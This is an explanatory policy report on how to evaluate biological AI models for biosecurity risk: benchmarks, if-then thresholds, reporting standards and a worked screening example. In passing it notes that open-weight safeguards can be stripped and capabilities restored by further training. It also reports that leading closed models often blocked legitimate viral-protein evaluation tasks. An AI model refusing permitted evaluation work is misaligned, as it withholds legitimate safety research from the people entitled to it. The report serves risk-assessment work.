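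Capability evaluations test more directly for the abilities that worry biosecurity specialists. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) introduced BioRiskEval, which assesses biological models on how well they model sequences, predict the effects of mutations and predict virulence. The paper found no comparable framework for such models, although several already existed for chatbots.

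*ABC-Bench* (2026) tests AI agents on biosecurity-related tasks, and major AI companies already use it before releasing models. Agents matched or exceeded experts on some of the tasks.

A high evaluation score does not show that a model would help someone cause an outbreak. "None of these evaluations directly measure biological risk," NTI warns. To judge risk from a score, a reviewer has to specify who might misuse the model, how, and which obstacle it would remove. If an attacker's main obstacle is laboratory skill, a model that only answers questions better may not help them much.

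Studies of chatbots illustrate the gap between digital and physical work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reviews a randomised study of 153 people in which access to mid-2025 chatbots did not significantly improve novices' completion of laboratory tasks, though it led to modest gains on intermediate steps. In another study, novices with chatbots were about four times as accurate on digital tasks as novices with only the internet. According to a later analysis, laboratory work is less of a barrier than the first study suggests, and the chatbots in that first study are now more than a year old.

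Low scores help rule out an ability only if the test was sensitive to it and the testers got the best performance they could from the model. If a model refuses a task, its score reflects its safeguards more than its underlying ability. This matters a great deal for open-weight models, because anyone who has the weights can remove the safeguards.

Evaluation is also expensive. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security judged it infeasible to have human experts regularly probe biological models before release, because there are hundreds of these models and many come from university groups with little money. It wants the government or a third party to provide a standard set of ready-made tests, starting with tests for abilities that could contribute to a pandemic.

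The center also warns that testing a biological model for a dangerous capability could itself produce a new and harmful design. Such a model can generate something nobody knew, whereas a chatbot mostly repeats what people have already written. The center therefore prefers to test with harmless substitutes wherever possible, and would have experts attack a model's safeguards instead, though this is useful only while the developers can still fix the model.

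### Agreeing on a threshold in advance

An if-then threshold sets the response to a test result before anyone sees the result. For example, a funder might decide that if a model exceeds a set score on a test for a capability of concern, its developer must use managed access. Many participants at the National Academies workshop supported such commitments. One thought that a 50% chance of something highly concerning among a model's proposed designs would be enough to justify precautions, without anyone having to make the designs to check.

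Thresholds would have helped with the disagreement Diggans described, because a cautious reviewer can't easily change a threshold that everyone agreed on months earlier. The experts would still have to argue about where to set it, but only once instead of for every model, and without knowing whose model it would affect.

The amount of computing power used in training is the easiest threshold to check, and the October 2023 executive order relied on it. Rivera (2025), in *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools*, calls it a poor proxy for risk because a specialised model can be very capable without much computing power. AlphaFold 2, for example, took about 3 × 10²¹ operations to train by Smith and colleagues' figure, roughly a thirtieth of the order's reporting threshold for biological models. Aharony adds that in several classes of biological model, larger models do not consistently outperform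 smaller ones.

The Johns Hopkins center would keep the computing threshold as one of three reasons to examine a model more closely. The other two are that the developers claim a capability of concern or that they trained the model on highly sensitive data. This seems the better use of the threshold, because a large training run is an easy way to flag a model for review, but a small one should not exempt a model from review.

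Rivera would set thresholds by capability, but concedes that these depend on agreed threat models and good tests. Developers tend to see strict controls as too prescriptive for risks they consider small and poorly defined. Rivera partly agrees, and thinks managed access is probably not the right measure for current tools because security experts have not specified which threats it should address. This is a strong objection to restricting many models now, but a much weaker one to paying for tests, which would help define the threats.

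### How developers should report their tests

A reviewer who did not run a test has to rely on the developer's account of it. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, found that AI companies' reports often leave out basic details, and proposed a reporting standard after consulting 23 experts. Its three-page template asks developers to explain:

- which threat the test relates to, and which results would rule a capability in or out;
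- how many questions or tasks the test contained and how the testers scored them;
- which version of the model they tested, with which safeguards switched on;
- the average and best scores, the uncertainty and the number of runs;
- how people or other suitable comparisons performed;
- what they concluded, what evidence would change their minds, and whether anyone notably disagreed.

The third item would show a reviewer whether a reassuring score came from a model with its safeguards on. The last would record the kind of dissent Diggans encountered, so a funder could see it before deciding.

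Publishing all the details could help someone misuse a model, and evaluators already hold back a lot. Only two of the 107 evaluations of AI agents in *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) are public. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers give sensitive details to an independent third party, such as a government AI safety institute, and include its statement in the report. Funders could use the same arrangement, but would have to choose third parties that outsiders trust.

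STREAM covers only the quality of the report, so a developer could follow it perfectly after running a weak test. Its first version is for benchmarks that companies mostly use on general-purpose AI, and it would need some changes for models that produce biological sequences instead of sentences. NTI's group plans a reporting template that should fit better, since the group's work also covers biological models. The group notes that even changing a model's reasoning-effort setting can alter its score, yet evaluators don't always report the setting.

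### Why models are harder to judge than experiments

A biosafety committee can ask a research team which agent it will handle, what it will change and where it will work. These questions have no fixed answers for a model that thousands of strangers may use for their own purposes.

The danger may appear only when someone combines the model with other tools. The Frontier Model Forum warns that biological tools and AI agents together may have abilities that evaluators miss when they test either one alone. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, gave seven agents a series of tasks with specialist tools. Many agents scored around 80% when asked which tool performs a given function, but all did worse on realistic scenarios. The agents could also operate two of the tools, though most did not succeed every time.

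Those results show that difficulty of use, which reviewers might count as a safeguard, is becoming less reliable, though they do not show that a novice could now design a weapon. A model that only a trained computational biologist could run in 2024 may be much easier to run with an agent's help, even though its weights haven't changed. A reviewer would have to test the model with the best available agents and then guess how much better next year's agents will be.

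Developers can also fail to foresee what others will do with a model. One participant in the National Academies workshop gave the benign example of scientists who found a way to design new proteins with a desired function by using tools that predict a protein's shape. Further training can also partly restore capabilities that developers left out, as Chan and colleagues report for Evo 2. A fair test of an open model therefore has to cover what a competent user could turn it into, as well as what it does at release.

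With a hosted model, a reviewer can correct an early mistake, because the host can repeat the evaluation each year and adjust access.

Reviewers usually can't determine a model's risk through laboratory tests either. Diggans pointed out that nobody can responsibly make the worrying proteins a model designs to test whether they would work as weapons. For a pathogen, such an experiment would probably fall under the US funding ban on dangerous gain-of-function research. The Johns Hopkins center adds that foreign governments could mistake official tests for a weapons programme. Computational checks also carry risks, because a program that accurately scored how dangerous a design was could help someone search for more dangerous ones.

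Héctor García Martín of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory told the workshop that this caution has a drawback, because predictions about new proteins improve less without laboratory data. García Martín suggested doing some risky experiments in tightly controlled government facilities. Such experiments might improve reviewers' tests, but they would be far too slow and hazardous to check individual models routinely.

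### Ten concerning papers among 10,000

Even good reviewers will raise mostly false alarms if dangerous papers are rare. In a hypothetical example, journals and preprint servers receive 10,000 submissions, 10 of which are concerning. Reviewers catch 8 of the 10 and wrongly flag 2% of the rest, or about 200 papers.

Correctly flagged = 10 × 80% = 8

Wrongly flagged = 9,990 × 2% ≈ 200

Share of flagged papers that are truly concerning = 8 ÷ 208 ≈ 4%

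The reviewers correctly clear 98% of the harmless papers, but they still flag 25 harmless papers for every harmful one they catch. If editors rejected every flagged paper, they would turn away about 200 harmless papers to stop eight harmful ones. A flag should therefore lead only to a second look.

Suppose specialists then spend 20 hours on each of the 208 papers. They recognise 90% of the truly concerning ones and clear 95% of the false alarms. About 17 papers remain, and seven of them are truly concerning. The share of truly concerning papers has risen from 4% to about 42%, which is high enough to justify asking those authors for tests or a different release plan.

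The second stage takes 4,160 hours, or about two and a half full-time jobs. It also reduces safety, since the specialists mistakenly clear about one of the eight concerning papers they receive. They can't catch the two that the first reviewers missed, because they never see those papers.

Changing the first stage has a large effect on the specialists' work:

| First stage | Papers flagged | Truly concerning | Specialist hours |
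|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 80%, wrongly flags 2% of 9,990 | 208 | 8 | 4,160 |
| Catches 95%, wrongly flags 10% of 9,990 | About 1,009 | 9 or 10 | About 20,200 |
| Catches 80%, wrongly flags 2% of 990 | 28 | 8 | About 560 |

In the second row, reviewers are more suspicious and find one or two additional concerning papers, but they spend about 16,000 more hours. In the third, an editor has already set aside everything except 1,000 papers on biological AI models, which include the same 10 papers. The quick questions that workshop participants proposed are meant to do this sorting. The third row may also be closer to reality for biological models, since the Global Risk Index gave its highest rating to 13 of the 1,131 tools it identified, or about 1%. However, it assessed only 57 of those tools, and a high rating does not prove that a tool is dangerous.

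Journals would struggle to measure how many concerning papers they missed. In the first row, the 9,792 unflagged papers include two concerning ones, so a random check of 500 would have only about a 10% chance of finding either. Organisers could learn more by adding unannounced mock submissions that look concerning but are harmless, and counting how many the reviewers catch.

### Who could staff a second stage

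Two and a half full-time jobs is a small workload for the whole of biology, but few people could do the work. A specialist needs to understand machine learning, the relevant biology and how people misuse it. Aharony observes that people who can evaluate biological models are mostly still training in universities or earning large salaries in industry.

Part-time work would widen the choice of reviewers. If 25 specialists shared the 4,160 hours, each would work about 166 hours a year, roughly one month full-time. Many would be academics who build such models themselves, so the organisers would have to avoid assigning them their competitors' work and pay them properly. A journal could not expect this much time from unpaid peer reviewers.

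The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security expects outside firms or nonprofits to do much of the testing, since the government can't evaluate every model. It suggests official guidance on choosing an evaluator, similar to NIST's cybersecurity advice for small businesses. It also suggests grants with extra money that researchers may spend only on evaluation. Companies that develop models may need protection for their trade secrets.

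No existing body is ready to do the whole job. NTI's group brings together many of the right people but will not evaluate or certify individual models. RAND plans to use a language model to screen new tools first and leave the judgement to experts, which could save time. But journals that tried this with a commercial chatbot might run into refusals. In tests by Lee and colleagues, the leading closed models, or the filters around them, often blocked legitimate evaluation tasks involving viral proteins, and a screening service would need to read papers on the same subjects.
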